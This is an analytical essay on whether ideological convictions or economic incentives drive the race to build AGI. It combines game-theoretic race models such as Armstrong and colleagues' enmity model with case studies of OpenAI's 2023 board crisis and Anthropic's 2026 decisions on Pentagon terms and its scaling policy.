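Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make the boldest claim about what these beliefs have done. As the abstract of Torres, in *TESCREAL*, puts it, the race to build AGI "emerged out of" a movement that dates back to the early 1990s. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping sets of ideas:

- *Transhumanism* favours using technology to enhance human bodies and minds.
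- *Extropianism* and *cosmism* look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds.
- *Singularitarianism* is the belief that people will create superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- *Rationalism* is a community, founded by Yudkowsky, that tries to improve how people reason.
- *Effective altruism* is the movement whose caution e/acc set out to counter.
- *Longtermism* gives great moral weight to the distant future.

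According to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal 2025), Gebru and Torres claim that the convictions of wealthy funders help drive the project, though they do not think everyone in the race holds these beliefs. There is some good evidence for their claim in how companies began. Altman has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, and many of Anthropic's founders and early backers had ties to effective altruism.

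The journalist Karen Hao, who spent three days inside OpenAI in 2019 and later wrote *Empire of AI*, found strong belief among its staff. She told TechCrunch, in *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI, AGI evangelists*, that people's voices shook "from the fervor of their beliefs in AGI". In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she describes two factions: "boomers", who expect AGI to bring utopia, and "doomers", who expect it to destroy humanity. One boomer told her that everything would become perfect after AGI, but he wasn't sure when she asked how it would feed people who had no food.

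Hao calls these beliefs quasi-religious because she saw no scientific evidence that anyone could build AGI. That claim was easier to defend in May 2025, when she gave the interview. AI has advanced so much since then that a person can expect AGI soon on ordinary evidence. She also says that both factions concluded they had to control the technology themselves, and this observation has held up better.

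The best argument that convictions drive the race is probably that they explain why some of the racers exist. Payoff-based models predict how fast a given number of racers will go, such as the three labs in Gan's model, but don't explain where the racers came from. OpenAI's founders distrusted commercial developers, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. Because they feared a dangerous race, both groups started labs that became competitors in it.

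Farrell draws a parallel with the sociologist Max Weber's argument that Calvinists' fear of damnation drove them to work hard and accumulate the capital that modern capitalism needed. Organized capitalism then came to dominate a world that had lost much of its religious enchantment. Belief in AGI may likewise have persuaded people to fund research that looked far too speculative for ordinary investors, and commercial incentives may keep the race going even if the belief fades, though Farrell says only "perhaps" and "perhaps not".

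The weak point of this view is that a race might have happened without the believers. By Hao's account, Google already employed much of the best AI talent when OpenAI began. Large companies might have built similar systems a few years later for purely commercial reasons, in which case the believers affected only the timing of the race and the number of competitors. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies AI, also objects that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of the field.

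### One faith or several

Brennan objects mainly that TESCREAL groups together people who want opposite things. Gebru and Torres include both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI, and Andreessen, who thinks stopping it is murder. Torres replies that this is a family dispute, and that even e/acc and effective altruism disagree mainly about timing, since both want to settle space and build a civilization across many galaxies.

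Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI is among the most important technologies for the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. But Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions, such as the belief that citizens should vote, and we would not explain an American election by their shared support for democracy. In Brennan's view, Torres confuses the premises of a debate with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

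Shared premises can explain why people consider AGI worth fighting over, but not why one person speeds up AI development and another calls for a treaty, since both hold those premises. Brennan thinks that difference comes from a disagreement about facts. Whatever their philosophy, someone who believes that AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change.

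Torres's deeper worry is what people will do for a goal they think infinitely valuable. If the end is paradise, Torres asks, "what exactly is off the table"? Some longtermist philosophers have argued that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh the certain deaths of many people now alive. Brennan answers that those who discuss such arguments mostly regard them as paradoxes to solve, and call refusing to follow them all the way "getting off the crazy train". Brennan also admits that these people have no principled way to decide where to stop.

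Most people in these circles seem to combine a strong conviction with ordinary moral limits, and they are hard to predict because either could prevail. A person who considered even a tiny chance of extinction worse than anything else would behave quite consistently.

In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein describes a church that Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered for the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Levandowski closed it in 2021 and revived it two years later, claiming a couple of thousand participants. Whether convictions about AI count as a religion matters less than what people will sacrifice for them. Resemblance to religion is a poor guide to that, since a church can ask very little of its members and an atheist may die for a political cause.

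### Racing without a reason to race

In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (April 2026), Katja Grace argues that the speed at which many people are building AI does not show that speed is their best selfish strategy, though supporters of the incentive view often assume it does. She imagines champions playing chess aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their playing chess does not make the event a chess tournament, and anyone there to win a prize is making a bad mistake.

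In her other image, several cities each hurry to pull a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can get one. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. If they contain soldiers, a city gains nothing by finishing first, however hard the others are pulling.

Grace is mainly concerned that people use the supposed race to justify imposing huge risks on others and to dismiss coordination as hopeless because the other side will never stop. Both excuses hold only if the incentives favour racing.

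The argument also leaves room for convictions. If racing is against the racers' own interests, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also maintain, profit and security alone cannot explain it unless the racers have misjudged them. But misjudgement is a good explanation, and Grace's example of the chess players suggests it. A defender of the incentive view could add that the interests of a company or a society differ from those of the individuals building AI. An executive who earns a fortune before the AI does any harm may be acting selfishly, even if the company and everyone else would have been better off without it.

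### Ideals as cover

Some critics suspect that AI leaders talk about humanity's future because it is profitable. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres's introduction to their paper, presents the promised utopia alongside the trillions of dollars Altman has said it would cost. Gebru and Torres also accuse companies of using talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability.

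Arguments that invoke competition with China attract the same suspicion. OpenAI has argued that some regulations, such as rules on the use of copyrighted material, would hurt the United States in the race. Hao told TechCrunch that Silicon Valley was arguably the only party to emerge unscathed from the contest with China. Farrell sees the Trump administration's policy as a shifting mix of American greatness and the interests of well-connected companies.

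Individuals face similar charges. The *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* page on Kris Yotam's wiki cites a New York Times report that a proposed minimum tax on billionaires led Andreessen to support Donald Trump. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* criticizes Altman for now using OpenAI's resources to fight democratic oversight of the company after he spent a decade warning about AI. These facts are consistent with cynicism, but also with a sincere belief that regulators would get in the way of something vital.

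Ideals and interests are especially hard to separate in Altman's case. In a 2013 blog post, he quoted a saying that the most successful people build religions, and added that building a company seemed to be the best way to do so. According to Hao, he made OpenAI a nonprofit with a grand mission because he could not match Google's money and needed another way to attract talent. She told Scientific American, in *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, that even after her reporting she found it very hard to tell whether he is a believer or just finds these beliefs politically useful.

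Altman's public statements don't settle whether conviction or ambition drives him. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* points out that a statement of principles he published in 2026 mentions AGI only in passing, which might suggest that his faith in it was for show. Yet *Built for broad benefit* still promises a "personal AGI" to everyone on Earth. When the interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* suggested that the story of OpenAI was one of personal ambition, Altman began with his long-held belief in AGI, an answer that either an ambitious man or a convinced one could have given.

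In a Prospect column, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman takes both doomers and accelerationists to be sincere. Farrell thinks that most people in these communities are no more hypocritical than anyone else, but that founders have trouble understanding criticism when their next round of funding depends on not understanding it. Farrell's view seems more plausible than treating people as either true believers or frauds, because people can come to believe what suits them and then act on it sincerely.

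Even a cynical AI executive depends on other people's convictions. A warning about China helps a company avoid regulation only if politicians fear a Chinese victory, and a mission attracts researchers only if they care about it. Hobbes's ambitious preachers could likewise raise a rebellion without believing their own sermons. Big Think quotes Hao as saying that Altman aligns OpenAI's staff through a "quasi-religious sense of purpose". Employees who joined for that purpose can also leave over it, so even a founder who cared only about money would have to run the company partly to suit them.

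## Can convictions be written into the payoffs?

Most convictions can be written into the payoffs, because a payoff records how much an actor prefers an outcome and leaves out the reason. The saints who wanted to feed different cities' children had payoffs, and so does an engineer who joined an AI company for its mission. If a company's staff care about its mission, a modeller can raise the payoffs of the outcomes that serve it, and the mathematics works as before. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes this kind of adjustment when it remarks that firms would pace more easily if they counted the harm to society.

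Some convictions resist the treatment, though, and a modeller can add the others so freely that the model stops explaining anything.

### From preferences to numbers

To rank outcomes that are certain, actors only need to compare any two of them and avoid circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Races involve chance, so it also matters *how much* an actor prefers one outcome to another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s, showed how to measure this.

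Suppose an official cares about three outcomes. The best is that her own country succeeds in building powerful AI first, the next is that a rival does, and the worst is an AI disaster. We can set the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. To find the value of the rival's success, we ask her to choose between that success for certain and a gamble that brings either her own country's success or a disaster. If she finds the two options equally good when the gamble gives her country a 50 percent chance of success, the rival's success is worth 0.5 to her. A more hostile official might find them equally good at 10 percent, which would make the rival's success worth 0.1.

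Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that people choose as if they were maximizing their average payoff, provided that their preferences meet four conditions:

- *Completeness* means that they can compare any two options.
- *Transitivity* means that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C.
- *Independence* means that adding the same chance of some third outcome to two options does not change which one they prefer.
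- *Continuity* means that if they prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B.

An official with a civilizational conviction can meet all four, as long as there is some gamble at which she hesitates.

### Enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013, published in a journal in 2016) introduced *enmity*, or e, to the theory of AI races as a measure of a team's hostility to a rival's success. A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The official who hesitated at 50 percent has an enmity of 0.5.

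In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team can overtake its rivals by taking slightly more risk when μ is small, but cutting safety rarely changes who wins when μ is large, because the teams then differ so much in capability.

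In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A lab can be unsure of its own capability even when it knows its budget and staff, because it may not know how hard the problem is. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same safety level s, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε.

1. Lowering safety helps the team only if its strongest rival is ahead by less than ε. The chance of this is ε/μ, so the team's chance of winning rises by that much.
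2. When the team wins instead of a rival, its expected payoff rises from s(1 − e) to s, a gain of se. The expected benefit of lowering safety is therefore εse/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The expected cost is ε/n.
4. In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

Safety can't exceed 1, so this formula applies only when μ is less than en. When μ is larger, cutting safety gains a team too little to be worthwhile, so every team chooses total safety.

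For two teams with μ = 0.5, the formula gives s = 0.25/e. The table applies the formula to enmities as high as 2, although Armstrong and colleagues exclude values above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. The last two columns, which I added, show how much each team would gain if both could be held to total safety.

| Enmity | Safety | Risk of disaster | Each team's average payoff | Payoff if both were totally safe |
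|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 87.5% | 0 | 0 |

In this model, the teams take no risks until enmity passes 0.25, and then the risk climbs quickly. The risk depends on the product of enmity (e) and the number of teams (n), so doubling the enmity is as dangerous as doubling the number of teams.

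At enmities of 0.5 and 1, the two teams are in Hobbes's predicament, in which both would be better off if someone made them be careful, but neither will be careful alone. At an enmity of 2, making the race safer gains them nothing, because each team has an even chance of winning and values its own success at 1 and its rival's at −1. At a still higher enmity, mutual safety would make both teams worse off, because it would make the rival's success more likely too. With five teams, this happens once enmity passes 1.25, since each team has a four in five chance of losing.

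A strong enough conviction can remove the teams' reason for wanting an authority, even though the payoffs can include that conviction. An authority could still threaten such teams, but it could not offer them a safety agreement that both preferred to the race unless it changed the prize, for example by making them build the AI together.

### How later models use enmity

Later researchers made the race more realistic and kept enmity, or something close to it.

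*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so the team with the highest score is no longer certain to win. In the original model with two teams, μ = 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 83 percent whether each team knows only its own capability or both know everything. Under Emery-Xu and colleagues' assumptions, however, open information is safer than private information unless small leads almost guarantee victory. When luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting safety, even if it knows that its rival is close.

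They also consider the possibility that the loser's tests cause a disaster. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because its own precautions remove only part of the danger. If a small lead is also enough to decide the race, the race can become extremely dangerous even when enmity is low.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models a race over time in which each state can use a risky technology now or wait until it understands it better. Enmity can only raise the risk, while most other quantities in the model can raise or lower it. In the model, a state that has fallen behind waits if the rivals are only moderately hostile, but gambles on the risky technology if they are very hostile and the state is close enough to have a chance.

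*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* has no explicit term for enmity, but its payoffs imply one. A state gets 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a safe loss and −C for a loss of control. Adding the same amount to all of a state's payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes what it chooses. If we add C to each payoff and divide by 1 + C, they become 1, 1 − W/(1 + C) and 0, so the enmity is W/(1 + C). When the winner takes everything (W = 1), the paper's cutoffs of about 1.6 and 8.9 for C correspond to enmities of about 0.38 and 0.10. Two equal states race if the enmity is above about 0.38 and pause if it is below about 0.10. In between, their choice depends on trust.

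In this conversion, W is at most 1 and C is never negative, so enmity cannot exceed 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cap enmity at 1, and Stafford and colleagues keep it below 1, which they call an important limit on where their analysis applies. These models therefore leave out anyone who would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory, a preference expressed in the Cold War slogan "better dead than red."

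Leaving such people out may be reasonable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses AI chips that could help enforce agreements, considers even an enmity of 1 unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. That is plausible for most governments, and people who repeat a slogan may not be ready to die for it. The same paper adds that a state with a milder view of defeat may be somewhat more tempted to break an agreement, because it loses less if it races and fails. Enmity always increases the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but that result may not hold in every model.

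A single number for enmity also doesn't show where the hostility comes from. Emery-Xu and colleagues give two sources, an existing rivalry and the damage that losing would do to a state's security. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives purely commercial reasons why enmity between firms might be low. Being first may bring little advantage, or a disaster might wreck an economy they all depend on.

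Suppose two pairs of developers both have an enmity of 0.5. In the first pair, the enmity comes from each developer's fear of losing its customers. In the second, it comes from each developer's belief that its rival is wicked. The model predicts the same race for both pairs. A promise to share the profits might lower the first pair's enmity to 0.25 and end the danger, but it would do little to reduce the second pair's enmity, because those developers may not want each other's money.

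### A team that doesn't care who wins

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity but suggest letting it vary as a refinement. The case below extends their model this way. Team A has an enmity of 0, so it wants the AI to succeed and doesn't care which team builds it. Team B has an enmity of 1. As before, μ is 0.5 and neither team knows its own or the other's capability.

If the other team were like A, both would choose total safety. Against B, A has a reason to compete, because B's AI is more dangerous. If A's safety exceeds B's by d, A wins only when its capability exceeds B's by more than d, which has probability (μ − d)²/(2μ²).

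If A lowers its safety by a tiny ε, its chance of winning rises by ε(μ − d)/μ². Each extra win replaces B's AI with one whose chance of success is higher by d, so the benefit is εd(μ − d)/μ². The downside is the extra risk in the cases where A would have won anyway, ε(μ − d)²/(2μ²). A therefore chooses the safety level where the two are equal, which gives d = (μ − d)/2, so d = μ/3, or about 0.17. A then wins 2/9 of the time, or about 22 percent.

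If B lowers its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε(μ − d)/μ², which is 4ε/3. B gets nothing when A wins, so each extra win is worth s, B's chance of success. But B's chance of success also falls by ε in the 7/9 of cases it would have won anyway. At B's best choice the gain and loss are equal, so 4s/3 = 7/9 and s = 7/12, or about 0.58.

*The outcome.* A's safety is higher by 1/6, which makes it 0.75. The risk of disaster is

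2/9 × 0.25 + 7/9 × 0.417 = 0.38,

or about 38 percent.

The selfless team, A, therefore cuts its precautions by a quarter, which is right by its own standards. If A took every precaution while B stayed at 0.58, A would win only about 1 percent of the time and the risk would rise to 41 percent. Even with this cut, the risk is far lower than the 75 percent between two hostile teams, because B can be more careful when A is not trying as hard to beat it.

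Emery-Xu and colleagues find something similar when they vary how much governments mind a disaster. They assume democracies mind more than autocracies. In their model, a democracy is less careful when it races against an autocracy than against another democracy.

The result changes if A can publicly bind itself to total safety before B chooses, and B believes the commitment. B can then win most of the time without hurrying, so it raises its safety to about 0.77. It wins about 85 percent of the time, and the risk of disaster falls to about 19 percent. A does better by sticking to this rule, even though it would be tempted to break it, than by responding flexibly to B. But if B doesn't take A's conviction seriously, A's sacrifice only makes things worse.

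### Priorities that no single number can express

A person may put one ideal absolutely first, so that no amount of anything else can make up for the slightest risk to it. Such preferences violate the continuity condition.

An official might put preventing a rival's victory before everything else but also want her country to be rich. She prefers a rich country without a rival victory to a poor country without one, and prefers both to a rival victory. She would not accept even a one-in-a-billion chance of the rival's victory in return for wealth, but if the chance were zero, she would strictly prefer the wealth. So no gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good to her as the middle one. Continuity requires that there be such a gamble, so no single scale of numbers can represent her choices between gambles.

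A ranked list of utilities can still represent her preferences. The first number is the chance of preventing the rival's victory, and the second is her country's expected wealth. She compares options by the first number and uses the second only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. Philosophers and economists call such an ordering *lexical* or *lexicographic*.

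Her choices remain consistent and often easy to predict, but game theory works less well. Suppose a lab wants to hide a forbidden training run at one of two sites, and an inspector can visit only one. The inspector only wants to catch the lab. The eastern site is slightly cheaper, but the lab cares first about escaping detection and only then about money.

The lab will choose whichever site the inspector is less likely to visit. If the inspector tosses a coin, the sites are equally safe, so the lab always chooses the cheaper eastern one. But then the inspector should always go east. No pair of plans is stable, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

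Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium if players can randomize, but his proof requires payoffs that are single numbers. If getting caught lowered the lab's payoff by 100 and using the eastern site raised it by 1, the inspector could go east 50.5 percent of the time. The lab would then do equally well at either site, so it could choose by tossing a coin, and neither side would gain by changing its plan.

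Replacing the ranked list with an infinite payoff doesn't solve the problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes rivals who dismantle their safeguards because they see the loss from coming second as "infinite". Taken literally, an infinite loss would make a 1 percent chance of coming second exactly as bad as a 99 percent chance, because the average payoff is minus infinity in both cases. A state with that payoff would have no reason to race, since racing would lower its chance of coming second but not to zero.

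Absolute priorities matter most when somebody tries to deter an actor. Suppose a developer gives its ideal a weight of 1,000, on a scale where a fine of 1 lowers its payoff by 1, and going fast raises the chance of achieving the ideal by 1 percentage point. Going fast is then worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to the developer, so only a fine above 10 will stop it. At a weight of 10,000, the fine would have to exceed 100, and if the weight has no limit, no fine is large enough.

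A regulator may not be able to tell these developers apart. If the law allows a fine of at most 5, all of them will pay it and carry on. They behave differently when going fast does less for the ideal. If going fast raised the chance of success by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth 1 to the developer with a weight of 1,000, so a fine of 5 would stop that developer but not the absolutist.

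We can look for absolutists in the same way, by asking what people will give up when their ideal is barely at stake. Officials who put AI leadership before everything else would close every hospital in the country to raise the chance of winning by one in a million. Hardly anyone behaves like this. People who refuse to say what they would trade their ideal for, as some do when psychologists ask, may still act as if they would trade it. I suspect most convictions about AI have large but finite weights, which fit easily into a payoff-based model.

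### Acting on principle

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, raised a different difficulty in the 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, which distinguishes two ways of caring about something beyond oneself. If other people's suffering makes you miserable and you help them, you act out of *sympathy*, and helping also makes you feel better. If their suffering doesn't make you worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you act out of *commitment*. A committed person may knowingly choose an act that leaves them worse off than an available alternative would.

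Economists had often used the same number to represent what people choose and how well off they are. Sen argues that the two differ when people act from commitment. His argument does not in itself rule out payoffs, because a modeller can use them to represent what people choose without treating them as a measure of welfare. Most game theorists now do this.

Commitment is harder to include in the payoffs when people care about what they do as well as how things turn out. An engineer might resign from an AI company because she thinks its next model is reckless, even though she will lose her salary and believes that a less careful replacement will slightly raise the risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs cover only who succeeds and whether there is a disaster, and on those terms her resignation is a mistake.

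The obvious way to repair the model is to count "a disaster in which I took part" and "a disaster in which I did not" as different outcomes. The engineer can then have a payoff for not taking part, and the model can again treat her as rational. This is a fair way to describe her, but the modeller now needs to know her principles in some detail. A modeller who knows only her payoff for resigning can't infer whether she would leak documents, join a protest or stay on to argue.

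Sen also suggests that people can rank their own preferences. A lab director may badly want to beat a rival but wish she cared less about it. In a prisoner's dilemma, she might choose to act as if she preferred mutual restraint to winning alone. If her rival did the same, both would do better than if both had raced, even by their original preferences. A model that gives each player a single ranking can't represent the conflict between what the director wants and what she would like to want, though the outcome of the race could depend on it.

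### Payoffs fitted after the fact

Writing convictions into the payoffs gives a modeller more ways to adjust them after every surprise. If a company races and then pauses, the modeller can conclude that it valued winning at first and safety more later, but payoffs chosen this way only restate what the company did.

Emery-Xu and colleagues come close to this in their historical examples. They explain that most states far behind in nuclear technology don't try to race, and that states such as North Korea do so only when "enmity is high enough". North Korea was certainly hostile to the United States, but they don't say how much enmity is enough, or how anyone could have measured it before the weapons programme began. They also report that South Africa's nuclear programme did not set off a race despite relatively high enmity, and they attribute this to its secrecy. Each explanation may be right,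 but together they would let a modeller attribute a race to enmity and the absence of one to something else. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations, and they could hardly serve as more than that.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, is a better test. American physicists went ahead with the first nuclear explosion despite worries that it might ignite the atmosphere, and Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to the fear that Germany would get the bomb first. They suppose that the United States would not have taken such risks if it had been racing Britain. This is a real prediction because anyone could have seen before the race which country was America's enemy.

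But it also implies that the risk-taking should have stopped once Germany was out of the race. In a note, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, as saying that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. A modeller could save the explanation by saying that the real rival by then was Japan or the Soviet Union. That may be true, but it would need evidence other than the risks themselves.

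The charge is therefore fair against some uses of payoffs, but not against payoffs in general. To answer it, a modeller must estimate an actor's enmity in one situation and use that estimate to predict the actor's behaviour in another. Suppose two teams with μ = 0.5 both choose a safety level of 0.5. The formula gives them an enmity of 0.5. If three equally hostile teams join, the formula predicts that safety will fall to 0.5/(0.5 × 5) = 0.2. If safety stays at 0.5, either the enmity has changed or the model is wrong, and the modeller has to find out which.

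Experimenters set the payoffs themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han specified beforehand what each choice would earn, so they could tell that their predictions had failed. Outside a laboratory, a modeller does not know in advance what Google or the Chinese government wants.

Firms can race into an expected loss without being fanatical. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Once the market is large enough, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A modeller who saw only this behaviour might attribute it to a strong faith in AGI, although the structure of the market is enough to produce it.

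### Where the preferences come from

Even well-measured payoffs leave out how people came to have them. A payoff-based model of the weaver's rebellion starts after the sermon.

Modellers know that this is a simplification. The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* takes as given how bad losing control would be, and the paper leaves it to future work to give each state its own belief about this. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims, and conclude that "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." Their formula can be used to estimate the benefit of reducing enmity, but it includes no mechanism for doing so.

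Doctrine can affect a team's enmity, e, through its beliefs about a rival. Suppose a team thinks that a rival's success would lead to tyranny with probability q, and would otherwise be as good as its own success. If the team considers tyranny as bad as a disaster, it values the rival's success at 1 − q, so e equals q. Enmity is then a belief about the rival rather than a measure of hatred, and evidence or argument might change it.

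With two teams and μ = 0.5, the risk of disaster is 50 percent if each team puts the chance of tyranny at one half. If someone persuades both teams that the chance is only one quarter, the risk falls to zero, even though they dislike tyranny as much as before. Hobbes's answer to the weaver was meant to work the same way.

Persuasion can also increase the risk of disaster. Two teams who put the chance of tyranny at 25 percent take no risks. If a manifesto or a speech convinces both that it is 30 percent, each lowers its safety to 0.83, which creates a 17 percent risk of disaster. Each team may then see the other cutting corners and conclude that only a dangerous regime would behave that way. If that raises their estimates to 50 percent, the risk of disaster also rises to 50 percent. The formula gives the correct risk for whatever beliefs the teams hold at the time, but it cannot predict that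 the first change in beliefs will lead to the second.

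## Do AI actors keep to their convictions when it costs them?

To find out how much a conviction matters to people, we have to see what they give up for it. Most behaviour in the AI race doesn't show this because, as with Andreessen's investments, people can usually serve their ideals and their interests with the same action. In September 2026, Axios quoted the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". He may have been expressing a civilizational ideal or ordinary national self-interest, and either would lead him to oppose a pause.

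A case is informative only if someone stood to lose money, power or safety by acting on their convictions.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all AI executives put preventing a catastrophe first and the other half care only about profit. If 90 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second would call for everyone to slow down together, an executive's call raises the chance that they belong to the first group from 50 percent to only 53 percent. Now suppose that 40 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second would slow down a lot on their own. An executive who does so has an 89 percent chance of belonging to the first group. One who does not still has a 39 percent chance, because most of the committed executives would not slow down alone either.

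### OpenAI's board

In November 2023, OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit board whose duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity rather than to investors. Four of the directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board's decision should have stood if conviction governed the company, but if money did, the people with a stake in OpenAI's commercial success should have been able to bring Altman back.

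Altman was back within days. Many employees demanded his return, as did Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. According to Fortune (2023), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, first offered Altman a job and then supported his reinstatement, which protected Microsoft whichever way the dispute went. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had voted to remove Altman, later supported his return.

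Helen Toner, another of the four, did not. According to New York Times sources relayed by Futurism, she said during the talks on Altman's return that destroying the company would fit its mission better than taking him back. That sounds like a transcendent interest, but Toner's own account is less dramatic. She told the Wall Street Journal that she had been answering a company lawyer's "intimidation tactics" and that the board had wanted to make OpenAI stronger, as The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"* reports. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, also covers her complaint about the lawyer.

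The OpenAI board's removal of Altman is a poor test of safety-driven conviction, because Toner said the board acted over a lack of trust in him and not over AI safety. Toner held firm and lost her board seat, but she and the other outside directors owned no shares in OpenAI, so they had no financial stake in the company to lose.

The employees' motives are also hard to determine, because their ideals and their financial interests could easily have favored the same choice. They had shares that a collapse could have made worthless, but many had also joined for the mission and may have thought that it needed a functioning company. Toner later said on a podcast that the employees had been given only two options, restoring Altman or watching OpenAI fall apart.

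The episode is better evidence about power than about conviction. The directors had the legal right to choose a chief executive, but the company's value lay in its employees, who could leave, and an investor was ready to hire them. Hobbes's question about what could force the army to obey also applies here, because the board had nobody to carry out its orders.

### Two decisions at Anthropic

Early in 2026, Anthropic kept to one principle at a price and gave up another at about the same time.

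The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for "any lawful use". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until a Friday to comply. As TechRadar reported, he threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would let the government force it to cooperate. Anthropic also stood to lose a $200 million contract, according to 3DTested's *Claude won't be allowed to engage in mass surveillance*.

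A company that cared only about profit would probably have accepted, especially since rivals could replace it. Amodei answered that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". President Trump announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand employees of the two companies then signed a letter urging their employers to resist similar pressure, while those employers were reportedly negotiating to take over the work.

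Anthropic's refusal is some of the best evidence that an AI company will accept losses for a principle. The contract itself was small compared with the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it sold shares to the public that November. The designation also turned out to be narrow. daily.dev summarizes Amodei as saying that it affected customers only where they used Claude directly under the department's contracts. But Anthropic could not be sure the designation would be narrow when it refused, and its decision should be judged by the losses that seemed possible at the time.

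Anthropic's stand had limits. The company did not object to military work as such, and it offered to do research to make autonomous weapons more reliable. In a later statement, it said that operational decisions belonged to the military and apologized for the tone of a leaked internal post. Amodei also thinks that principles help a company recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that many of the people Anthropic hired came because of some responsible practice, and that other companies took an interest in the practice once candidates gave them this reason. If he is right, better recruitment makes up for part of what a company loses by keeping to a principle.

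In the second decision, by contrast, Anthropic dropped a safety commitment. Since 2023, it had published a *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. PC Gamer quotes the company's original commitment to temporarily pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy without that commitment.

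Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the new policy avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a clear example for people who explain the race by incentives. The company made a promise when it was easy to keep and dropped it when competition made it hard to keep. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything.

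But a sincere believer could have made the same choice. If Anthropic's leaders think they are more careful than their rivals, they could conclude that a pause would raise the chance of catastrophe by letting a rival take the lead, as in the earlier example of two labs that care only about safety. Anthropic's later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks everyone should do. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

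Whatever its motive, a company that drops its pledge under pressure will find it harder to make rivals believe the next one. That is a strategic disadvantage, because in the example of a selfless team racing a hostile one, a promise of total safety halved the risk of disaster only if the rival believed it.

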